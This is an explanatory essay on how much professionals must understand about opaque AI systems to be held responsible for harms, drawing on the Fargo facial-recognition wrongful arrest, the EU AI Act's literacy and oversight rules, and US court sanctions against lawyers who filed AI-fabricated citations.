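# What users must understand about an AI system to be held responsible for it

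## Responsibility, knowledge and opaque systems

Lawyers, doctors, engineers, police officers and other professionals now rely on AI systems for parts of their work, from finding case law to reading scans. When a wrong output harms someone, the user who relied on it is usually the first candidate for blame. Ordinarily, people are responsible only for what they knew or should have known. But many AI systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot follow how the system gets from input to output, and with some systems nobody can. Moral philosophers, professional regulators and courts differ on how much a user must understand about such a system before it is fair to hold that user responsible.

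A case from North Dakota involves most of the difficulties. In spring 2025 a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran a suspect's fake ID through facial recognition software. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that the search turned up a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential lead. West Fargo police passed her name to Fargo police, and a Fargo detective requested a warrant. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, he reportedly wrote that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, and nobody from his department contacted her first. Lipps spent more than five months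 in custody, part of it in Tennessee while courts there dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She says she lost her home and her car.

Much of this comes from the complaint in her $10 million suit against the city and the detective. The city denies her allegations and wants the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026), although the police chief at the time had conceded "investigative errors" in March. The detective was a user of the software because he relied on its output in his work, even though he did not run it himself.

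### What "responsible" can mean

Whether the detective is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from obligation and from mere causation. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but it is doubtful that they are to blame if they had no reason to expect it. Four senses of responsibility matter for professionals who use AI, and they require different amounts of knowledge.

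Blame has the strictest requirements of any form of responsibility. Calling the detective blameworthy means holding the wrongful arrest against him personally, which seems fair only if he knew, or should have known, what he was doing.

A person can owe an explanation while knowing less than blame would require. The philosopher David Shoemaker treats answerability as a distinct form of responsibility that concerns a person's judgements about what there was reason to do. The detective can owe Lipps and the court an account of why he sought the warrant even if he is blameless, and a truthful account may clear him. He needs to know his own grounds, including what he took the match to establish, but he need not have foreseen the harm. A user who can only reply that the computer produced the name has offered no grounds of their own.

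A professional duty exists before anything goes wrong, and it often requires knowledge. A detective who has never learned what a facial recognition match is worth as evidence must still establish probable cause, and his ignorance may itself breach his duty. Other duties require little understanding. Fargo's new rules, as described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), involve unit commanders before anyone uses the technology to identify a suspect, limit searches to state and federal bodies, and require commanders to track every submission. An officer could follow all of these rules without knowing anything about how the software works.

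Legal liability covers the widest range. In negligence, courts compare the defendant with a reasonable member of the profession (the standard of care), so personal ignorance is no defence. Strict liability does not require even that comparison. The keeper of an escaped tiger is liable for the damage however careful he was and whatever he knew, and many legal systems treat the makers of defective products in a similar way. Lipps's suit, which is not a strict liability claim, alleges false arrest, malicious prosecution and inadequate training. It claims that the police knew a facial recognition match should never be the sole basis for charging someone. That alleged knowledge concerns the tool's limits, and her lawyers do not accuse anyone of failing to understand its inner workings.

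### The epistemic condition

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person acted freely. The epistemic condition requires that the person's state of knowledge allows others to properly hold them accountable. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller, 2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, gives an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John must seemingly be aware of four things.

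One is the act itself, under a suitable description. If John thinks the button is a light switch, he does not know that he is starting a treadmill. This requirement matters most in the Fargo case. The chief said that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs along with the ID, according to MPR News' *Fargo-Moorhead News* (2026). WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that they also mistook the ID for the one used in Fargo's own case on 9 May. If the detective who sought the warrant shared those assumptions, he knew that he was asking for Angela Lipps's arrest but not that his request was based on a picture on a forged card.

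John must also be aware of the consequences. Some philosophers require him to foresee the kind of harm that occurred, a broken arm. Others require only that he foresee somebody getting hurt, and many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The choice matters for users of AI because they seldom predict the particular error. Any detective can foresee that a bad identification may put an innocent person in jail, even though none would foresee that this woman would lose her car.

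John must also be aware of the moral significance of his action. On a strict reading, he must believe that what he is doing is wrong. On a looser one, he need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as that it will injure Mary. Finally, he must believe that he has an alternative, such as leaving the button alone. Carolina Sartorio disputes this last requirement, arguing that people can be blameworthy even when they believe they had no other option, so long as that belief played no part in their deliberation. Whether or not she is right, the detective had many options.

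The awareness required for responsibility need not amount to knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man's belief that he has arsenic is true but badly founded, so he does not know it, yet he is still a murderer. Some philosophers go further and hold that awareness of a risk can be enough. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who admits that an act may well be wrong can be blameworthy for doing it, even if their uncertainty is not their fault. If he is right, a user who does not understand an opaque system at all can still be open to blame if they realise that it might be wrong and that someone will be harmed if it is.

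In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) states the condition more exactly, in a form meant to fit machines as well as people. An agent who performs action *a* is responsible for outcome *o* only if *a* caused *o* and the agent believed that some other available action would have let them avoid being responsible for it. Beckers expresses this in probabilities, where Pr(*o* | *a*) is how likely the agent thinks *o* is if they do *a*. The agent falls short, first, when there was an alternative *a′* with Pr(*o* | *a′*) < Pr(*o* | *a*). Suppose *o* is the jailing of an innocent woman, *a* is requesting a warrant immediately and *a′* is requesting one after further checks. The detective has to compare the two likelihoods, but he doesn't need to know how the software arrives at a match to do so.

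### Culpable ignorance and tracing

Suppose the detective sincerely believed the surveillance photographs had gone through the software. His ignorance then seems to excuse him, just as it would excuse John, who thought his switch controlled a light. Most philosophers would add that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for it. They call this culpable ignorance. Holly Smith called the earlier act or omission that causes such ignorance a "benighting act". For example, John may have thrown away the instruction booklet or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill".

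His blame for what he does later is then derivative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls responsibility direct when a person meets every condition for it at the time of the act, and derivative when the person fails to meet some condition then but met it at a suitable earlier time. Following responsibility back to that earlier time is called tracing. A pilot who starts her take-off without knowing that the gust lock is still engaged is blameworthy if she is to blame for not knowing. In Fargo, the obvious candidate for a benighting omission is the failure to ask West Fargo which pictures it had submitted.

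Tracing has a well-known difficulty. If blame requires awareness, then presumably blame for the benighting omission does too, so the detective must have realised that he ought to ask and not asked. If he did not realise it, there must be a still earlier failure, perhaps a training session that he skipped, and the same requirement applies to that. Michael Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy have defended versions of this argument, and they conclude that the chain can end only in an act that somebody performed while consciously believing it to be wrong. Such acts are rare or hard to identify, so most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be unjustified. Blame for ignorance about AI would be especially hard to justify, since few professionals decide that they ought to find out how far a tool can be trusted and then deliberately refuse.

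Most philosophers think something in the argument must be wrong, though they disagree about what. William FitzPatrick argues that the chain can end in intellectual vices such as laziness, overconfidence and incuriosity, whether or not the person recognised them as vices. Levy objects that a person who sees no reason to inquire cannot rationally be expected to do so. This objection has some force against blaming someone for a whole outlook on life, but much less against blaming a detective, whose job consists largely of inquiring. Capacitarians drop the demand for awareness and require only that the person should have known better and could have, given the evidence, the opportunity to take it in and their own mental capacities. Their test is the closest in spirit to negligence, so there is reason to expect professional rules to resemble it.

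Even on that test, the detective has some defense. The complaint alleges that the department did not adequately train its officers to use facial recognition. If that is true, the claim that he could have known better is weaker, and more of the fault lies with whoever should have trained him. People disagree about whether merely choosing to rely on a tool one does not understand can count as the earlier fault. Tracing also applies only to what the person could have learned, and some things about AI systems may not be learnable.

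### Why trained systems are opaque

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. If a bank's program rejects every expired card, a competent reader can find the line of code that does so. To make a trained model, developers instead start with a network containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. They run examples through it, measure how far the outputs are from the right answers, and use an automatic procedure to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the model performs well, and whatever it has learned is stored in the weights.

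In a typical facial recognition system, a network converts each photograph into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that lists for two pictures of the same person are closer together and lists for different people are further apart. A search then returns the stored photographs whose lists are closest to the new picture's. Programmers don't write rules for comparing particular features, such as noses. An engineer could therefore inspect every weight in the network and still be unable to explain, in terms another person could assess, why a search returned one person's photograph and not another's.

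Opacity is relative to a person and comes in degrees. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. He draws heavily on Jenna Burrell's work to distinguish three sources of opacity: institutions may not disclose which systems they use or how these work, people may lack the expertise to follow an existing explanation, and even the best-trained experts may not grasp the whole of a machine learning system.

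Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also start from Burrell, but they distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when somebody could understand it but this user cannot, either because they lack the skill or because it has too many parts to examine before the next version replaces it. It is opaque in principle when no human can understand it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had earlier described a similar extreme in computer simulation, calling a process essentially opaque if creatures like us could never know all its relevant steps. Wood and Rebera hold that almost every system trained on large amounts of data is opaque in both ways. They argue, in part, that training determines some of such a system's program, and people cannot tell which parts came from human instructions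 and which from the data. This may not make the system impossible to understand, since the developer can at least inspect every weight, but the difference matters little to a user with a deadline.

A user's responsibility depends more on why a system is opaque than on how opaque it is. If the user doesn't know something because it was kept secret, the fault lies first with whoever kept the secret. The Fargo chief said that his executives had not known West Fargo had bought its own system, and that they would not have allowed its use. If the user lacks skill, blame can be traced to an earlier choice in the usual way, because they could have taken a course, asked a colleague or declined the task. But if nobody can understand the system, the user is not to blame for failing to understand it, since no earlier diligence would have helped. Any blame must then be for failing to understand something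 else.

### Four things a user might understand

Understanding an AI system can mean at least four things: understanding its mechanism, following its reasons, knowing how reliable it is, and checking its results. A user can do one of these without the others, and the Fargo case shows that they affect responsibility differently.

Understanding the mechanism means knowing how the system computes its outputs, including the network, the lists of numbers and the search for near neighbours. This knowledge would have helped the detective little. According to the chief, the mistake concerned which photographs West Fargo had submitted, and a full course in machine learning would not have told the detective that.

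Following the reasons means knowing why the system gave this particular output, which does not require understanding the mechanism. Vaassen points out that a person can understand that turning a volume switch changes the sound without understanding the circuit between them. In Fargo, perhaps no one could have found out some of the reasons, such as which features of the two faces made their lists of numbers similar. But one question to West Fargo would have revealed the coarser reason, that Lipps's name came up because her photograph resembled the picture on a fake ID. The answer would also have exposed a gap in the evidence, since a match to the picture on a forged card does not establish that the woman holding the card has that face.

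To know how reliable a system is, a user must know how often, where and in what way it goes wrong. Reliability is separate from transparency, since an opaque system may be reliable and a transparent one may be bad. KEYT reported that West Fargo police used Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs taken from the internet. If, purely for illustration, the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every ten million comparisons, a search through three billion photographs would produce about 300 wrong candidates. If the real thief were not in the database, every candidate would be wrong. A detective can follow that arithmetic without knowing anything about neural networks. There were also warnings. The search had returned Lipps only as a potential match, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists earlier arrests of the same sort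 in Detroit, Reno and New York, among other places. That list cannot supply an error rate, because it leaves out the searches that went well, but it shows that a match can be badly wrong.

Checking a result means establishing that it is right by means that do not depend on the system. The detective seems to have checked something if he compared Lipps's features, build and hair with the suspect's. According to the complaint, the two women differed in build, facial features and tattoos, so he may have compared them badly. Even a careful comparison of faces would have been weak support, because the software had picked Lipps out of billions of photographs by her face. Such a search would be expected to find a strong likeness whether or not she was the thief. Evidence of her whereabouts did not depend on the software. The bank records that freed her covered the dates of the thefts, so they existed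 before the warrant was issued. The detective might have needed a subpoena to see them, but he could have telephoned her without one.

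## What the EU AI Act asks users to understand

Few laws deal directly with what people must understand about the AI systems they use at work. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the EU as the only region with binding AI literacy duties. Article 4 imposes a light duty covering nearly every kind of AI system. Articles 13, 14 and 26 are stricter, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

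The Act places these duties on providers and deployers rather than on users as such. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and supply them under their own name. Deployers use AI systems under their own authority for non-personal purposes. A hospital that buys software for reading scans is a deployer, and the radiologist it employs is a user. If she fails to understand the software, she does not breach Article 4, but the hospital may breach it by doing nothing to train her. A user can also be a deployer, because a deployer may be a single person. In *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide for freelancers, Clemens (2026) concludes that someone who drafts client proposals with a chatbot is a deployer, "staff or no staff". On that reading, a lawyer in sole practice who drafts with a chatbot is also a deployer.

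### The two versions of Article 4

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the official text of Article 3(56), which defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need for "an informed deployment of AI systems" and for awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. Of the four things a user might understand, this is closest to knowing how reliable the system is, since nobody can make an informed decision to use a system without some idea of how often and where it fails. The definition does not cover how a system computes its outputs or why it produced a particular one.

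The original Article 4 applied from 2 February 2025 until 27 July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it. Cabral (2025) quotes the original text in full in his analysis of the duty.

| | From 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy | Take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy |
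| Level that individuals must reach | "Sufficient", with no definition | None that the organisation has to guarantee |
| Whose literacy counts | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same |
| What the measures must take into account | People's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and those on whom the system is used | The same |
| What public authorities must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and Member States must support organisations, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations |

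The original text required organisations to do their best to bring staff to a sufficient level, so a regulator could have argued that a particular employee fell short. Now the regulator can ask only whether the organisation took suitable measures. An employer whose staff attend a reasonable course and learn little from it has probably complied. Clemens repeats a common description of the change, that a duty to achieve a result became a duty to make an effort. This slightly overstates the difference, because organisations only ever had to do their best.

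Those measures also affect how much a user is to blame for a later mistake. On the capacitarian test, a course the employer offered counts as an opportunity to know better. A training record that protects the employer can therefore count against the employee. An employee who was offered no course has a better excuse.

### How the duty survived

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, which would have removed the direct duty on organisations. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the amendment as replacing a mandatory requirement. Parliament's negotiating position kept a softer duty, under which organisations would still have to help improve their staff's AI literacy. Members adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation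 of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The provisional agreement of May 2026 already contained the phrase now in the law about supporting the development of AI literacy.

Parliament and the Council explain in a recital that they made the amendment because stringent obligations would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and because such obligations create an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The German learning platform KI-Campus, in *EU AI Act* (2026), welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic recalibration and was pleased that Article 4 had been kept.

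The original article already required organisations to consider their staff's experience and the context of use, so a translation agency never owed the same level of literacy as a hospital. This weakens the point about different types of organisation. A better argument for the softening is that nobody knew what "sufficient" meant. Clemens writes that a training industry formed around this uncertainty. Velasco and colleagues, who are among the critics, report that the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and general populations, and that researchers had checked few of them beyond basic validity. A duty to bring staff to a given level is hard to obey or enforce fairly if no one can measure whether they have reached it.

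Velasco and colleagues object that the softening reduces organisations' legal exposure without defining literacy any better. They argue that companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, whereas the law is about whether staff understand how systems fail and cause harm. Someone who writes prompts fluently may still not notice when a model's output is misleading. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any public or private programme achieves what Article 4 calls for, which leaves open whether better training could.

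They would set the required knowledge by role. Everyone in an organisation would learn what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and that outputs can be false. People whose jobs involve a particular system would learn its limits, its typical failures and how to verify what it produces. People who oversee high-risk systems would also learn how to recognise malfunction and bias and when to intervene, and the organisation would assess their competence at least once a year. This standard is more useful than either version of Article 4 because it explicitly covers checking the result. But the vagueness it is meant to fix was already there in 2024, so that vagueness is a stronger objection to the original wording of Article 4 than to its softening.

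### What regulators expect

The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Board's recommendations must set out common objectives. The Commission had already collected more than 40 examples from companies and public bodies, but its *AI talent, skills and literacy* warns that copying them does not create a presumption of compliance.

The main guidance on AI literacy under the Act is the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*. The 2025 version cautions that having staff read a system's instructions may not be enough. But organisations did not have to measure what employees knew, according to *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Commission also expected people who act as a "human in the loop" to understand the systems they oversee, according to Data Protection Report's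 *AI literacy* (2025).

The Commission updated these answers on 27 July 2026. Clemens quotes the new version as requiring no certificate or particular course. Organisations should give staff a general understanding of AI, and should consider their own role and the risks of the systems they use. In one example, a company's staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts should know about its specific risks, such as hallucination, in which a system presents false content as fact. Clemens's own standard requires slightly more than knowing what kinds of errors the system makes. He thinks a person who can explain why a language model invents sources has done enough, and that explanation would include a little of the mechanism.

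*AI literacy*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends three stages of training, none of them binding. Staff would begin with the basics of data and AI, including machine learning and large language models. They would then study the technical aspects, risks and legal classification of the systems their organisation uses, and finally train for their particular role. The suggested content explains more about how AI works than Article 4 requires, but does not list methods for checking an output. An accountant could complete the first two stages and understand roughly how a language model produces text without having practised tracing a figure back to the ledger.

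In its guidance, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur also considers that poor AI literacy may breach a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed, and it therefore advises organisations to document their training. Since the advice is addressed to organisations, the duty is presumably primarily theirs. The regulator cites no judgment, and a civil court could disagree. If the regulator is right, though, an organisation could comply with Article 4 and still be negligent. For example, it might give everyone sensible training, then put an employee who had plainly understood none of it in charge of a consequential decision. Article 4 does not require the organisation to guarantee that employee's literacy, but a court deciding a negligence claim would consider whether a careful organisation would have relied on that employee.

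Commentators disagree about whether Article 4 covers systems outside the Act's risk categories. Cabral argues that it cannot, because the Act defines AI literacy by reference to people's rights and obligations under the Act, and in his view they have none for those systems. This is hard to sustain because Article 4 is itself an obligation, which makes the argument nearly circular. The 2026 recital also counts against it, since it describes the original duty as falling on "all providers and deployers of AI systems". The Bundesnetzagentur applies the article to organisations of every size and sector, and expressly includes chatbots.

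Enforcement is possible but weak. National authorities have been able to supervise compliance with Article 4 since 2 August 2026, and Clemens reports that the Commission considers them more likely to act when an incident can be traced to a lack of training. Cabral points out that the Act's list of fines omits Article 4, although Member States may add their own penalties. The 2026 regulation makes an exception for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these systems and may fine breaches of any applicable provision, even one missing from the ordinary list. On its face, that includes Article 4. The AI Office could therefore fine an AI developer whose staff work with the developer's own chatbot, while a law firm or hospital that bought the same chatbot would remain under national supervision.

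Private claims are also possible, but Cabral expects claimants to struggle to prove that poor AI literacy caused their loss, even with the help of the new EU Product Liability Directive. He adds that data protection law may require staff training when an AI system processes personal data, whether or not Article 4 applies.

### The stricter rules for high-risk systems

In 2026, Parliament and the Council postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 without changing their wording, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is itself such a product. In general, only Article 4 will apply to a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot.

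Even after those dates, some users will work with systems that do not have to comply, because providers may keep selling a model already on the market as long as its design does not change significantly. The Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 for regulated products where product legislation gives equivalent protection. What a doctor must be able to understand about a diagnostic system may therefore depend on medical device law.

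The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Interpreting an output can mean understanding what it means or why the system produced it. If a credit-scoring system gives an applicant 0.7, a bank employee may need to know that 0.7 is the estimated probability of default, or why this applicant received that score.

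The required contents of the instructions for use support the first reading. Providers must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also state how it performs for specific groups of people. All of this information concerns reliability. Providers must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable", so the requirement does not exclude systems that cannot provide it. Details of the training data are the closest the required information comes to describing the mechanism, and providers must give them only when appropriate. Deployers would mostly use these details to judge whether the system had been trained on cases like theirs.

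**Article 14(4): what overseers must be able to do.** Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out:

- They must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The first part is knowing the reliability. Monitoring also requires some way of checking results, because a wrong output often looks just like a right one.
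- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. This is knowledge about oneself, so it is not one of the four things. It does presuppose knowing the reliability, since people rely on a system too much only in comparison with how far it can be trusted.
- They must be able to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring overseers to follow the reasons. If no tool can reveal them, however, the overseer may have to manage with knowing what the output means.
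- They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. A sensible decision to override needs a ground, which could be that the system is known to fail in such cases (reliability) or that other evidence contradicts it (checking the result).
- They must be able to intervene or stop the system safely. Pressing the button takes only practical skill, although knowing when to press it depends on knowing how the system fails.

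No item on this list requires an overseer to understand how the system works internally. The provider must enable understanding "as appropriate and proportionate", and can do so even if a particular overseer never reads the instructions. An overseer who ignores good information does not breach Article 14, though they may well be culpably ignorant.

Article 14(5) contains the Act's clearest requirement to check a result. Before a deployer acts on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as a facial recognition search, at least two competent people must separately verify it. Member States may exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate. As in Fargo, comparing the same two faces again would add little, so the verifiers would need evidence independent of the software. Article 26 also bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects for a person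 based solely on the output of such a search.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not define the necessary competence, but it must be enough to do the five things listed in Article 14(4). That mainly requires knowing how reliable the system is and having some ability to check its results. Cabral concludes that an overseer needs deeper and more specialised knowledge of the particular system than Article 4 requires of staff in general.

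Article 26 also requires overseers to have authority, which concerns control rather than knowledge. A nurse may know that a triage system ranks a certain type of patient too low and still be unable to change the ranking without a manager's approval. It would be unfair to blame her for the ranking, however well she understood the system. Requiring authority makes it harder for an employer to appoint an overseer who can be blamed for the system's decisions but cannot change them.

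Other parts of Article 26 add to what deployers must know. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant to the system's purpose. Such a duty might have helped in Fargo, where the search used the picture from a forged ID. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. For these tasks, somebody in the organisation has to know what suitable inputs and normal performance look like, but nobody needs to know the network's weights.

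It will be hard to establish whether an overseer meets these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough and when they recognise their own automation bias. A radiologist who can state the error rate given in the instructions may still trust the system on a scan it has misread. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 13, 14 and 26, and these could specify what counts as sufficient evidence of competence. If they do not, each deployer will have to set its own test and defend it if an overseer misses an error.

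## What competence rules ask of lawyers

Lawyers in the United States personally owe a stricter duty than anything in Article 4. A lawyer who falls short can lose a fee, a client or a licence, whatever training the firm offered. The duty comes from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and the states adopt, with changes, as binding rules. Rule 1.1 requires the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. In 2012 the ABA amended Comment 8 on that rule to say that keeping up with legal practice includes keeping up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

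Knowing a technology's benefits and risks is close to knowing how reliable it is. A lawyer who blacks out names in an electronic document needs to know that the text may remain under the black boxes, but not how the file format stores it.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee explained in Formal Opinion 512 how the rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts cite it. Under the opinion, lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use, though they need not become experts. A general awareness that chatbots make mistakes would therefore not be enough. Lawyers may study the tool themselves or draw on others' expertise, and they must keep their understanding current as the tool changes.

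Lawyers can easily learn about a tool's reliability from others in this way. A firm's technology specialist might tell a partner that a research tool finds the right statutes but often misquotes judgments. The partner can act on that warning without knowing why the tool misquotes. But she can't tell from it whether the quotations in her next brief are right, so somebody still has to look them up.

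The committee wrote that the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a legal data company ("GAI" is generative AI). The committee's main example is a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she may not have to read all the rest. The committee added that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives her good reason to rely on it. But it held that the lawyer is "fully responsible" for the work, however much she checks.

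These statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose a lawyer has a tool summarise 400 leases for a client who is buying an office building. He checks 40 of the summaries against the leases and finds no mistakes, but one of the other 360 omits a clause that lets the largest tenant leave early. The client buys the building and the tenant leaves. If "fully responsible" means that the lawyer must bear the cost of every error, the permission to sample did not protect him. Much like the keeper of the escaped tiger, he is liable even if he was careful.

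The phrase may mean only that he cannot blame the tool for the error. He would then have to tell the client, correct the advice and explain why he thought 40 leases were enough, but he would not have been incompetent if a careful lawyer would have thought so too. This milder reading fits Rule 1.1 better, because the rule requires what is reasonably necessary, not a guaranteed result. But the committee did not state this reading or say how many leases to read. A cautious lawyer may conclude that only reading all 400 is safe, which would remove much of the reason for using the tool.

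Lawyers have less room for judgement with court filings. The committee expected them to review AI output, including the analysis and citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. Almost every lawyer whom a court has punished over AI made mistakes in a filing.

### Mata and Fletcher

In early 2023, two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. Their filing in *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers had done his research with ChatGPT and testified that he had not thought it could invent cases. His ignorance was easier to excuse then, when ChatGPT was about three months old, than it would be now.

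Judge Kevin Castel punished him for more than ignorance. After the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases, the court ordered copies, and the two lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its entry on Mata records that Castel found the lawyers had acted in bad faith through "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. He fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

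Conscious avoidance means suspecting something and choosing not to confirm it. This makes Mata an easy case for the epistemic condition. Even philosophers who think blame must trace back to a knowing wrong could accept that the lawyers were to blame, because they had strong signs that the cases were false and stood by them anyway.

Three years later, judges were much less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an identity theft case, the trial judge penalised the claimant's lawyer and his firm for failing to investigate the claim. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, filed a reply brief in the appeal against that penalty. The Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief.

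Writing for the court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) said that if ignorance of the risks of filing unverified AI text had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She pointed to the many news stories, training sessions, scholarly articles and warnings from judges. Her reasoning resembles the capacitarian test because it depends on what a lawyer could have known rather than what the lawyer suspected.

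Hersh had not pleaded ignorance of AI, though, so the remark about ignorance did not decide the case. She first said that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. When the judges asked directly, she admitted using it, but only to organise her arguments and shorten long paragraphs. They did not believe her. They searched the free legal databases she named and found none of the false quotations. The court fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

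Other judges have treated candour as a reason for leniency. Vaquill recounts that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges said that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they moved to correct their filing. Because penalties also depend on candour, their size is a poor guide to how badly a lawyer misunderstood the tool.

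### The lawyer who did not know the tool

Two months after Fletcher, ignorance was more directly at issue in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Kentucky and three other states. The lawyer admitted his mistake and said he had not known the program.

John Farris pleaded guilty to the crimes he was charged with. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which increased his offence level under the federal sentencing guidelines. Farris appealed that finding. His lawyer, Steven Howe, represented him at public expense and had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. Howe had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the brief. He then spent six hours adding to it, and later repeated the process for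 the reply brief. The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The brief contained three false quotations, which it attributed to the commentary on the sentencing guidelines and to two earlier decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The sources were real, but none contained the quoted words, and the judges could not find similar words elsewhere. The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court had set aside an increase, but only because of how the trial judge had counted the participants. The defendant in that case had conceded that he directed and supervised others, so the decision did not help Farris.

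The judges ordered Howe to explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. He replied that his office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025, that he had not used it this way for an appeal before, and that he was "not familiar" with it. He admitted he had not adequately reviewed and verified the draft, and he accepted full responsibility.

The court wrote that lawyers who use a technology should know how it can be misused and how it can lead to errors, and added that this also applies to tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Howe therefore should have known how such a tool typically fails. The judges did not suggest that he should have known how the tool was built or why it produced those three quotations. The cases were real, but this did not absolve him, because false quotations and misleading arguments had still reached the court.

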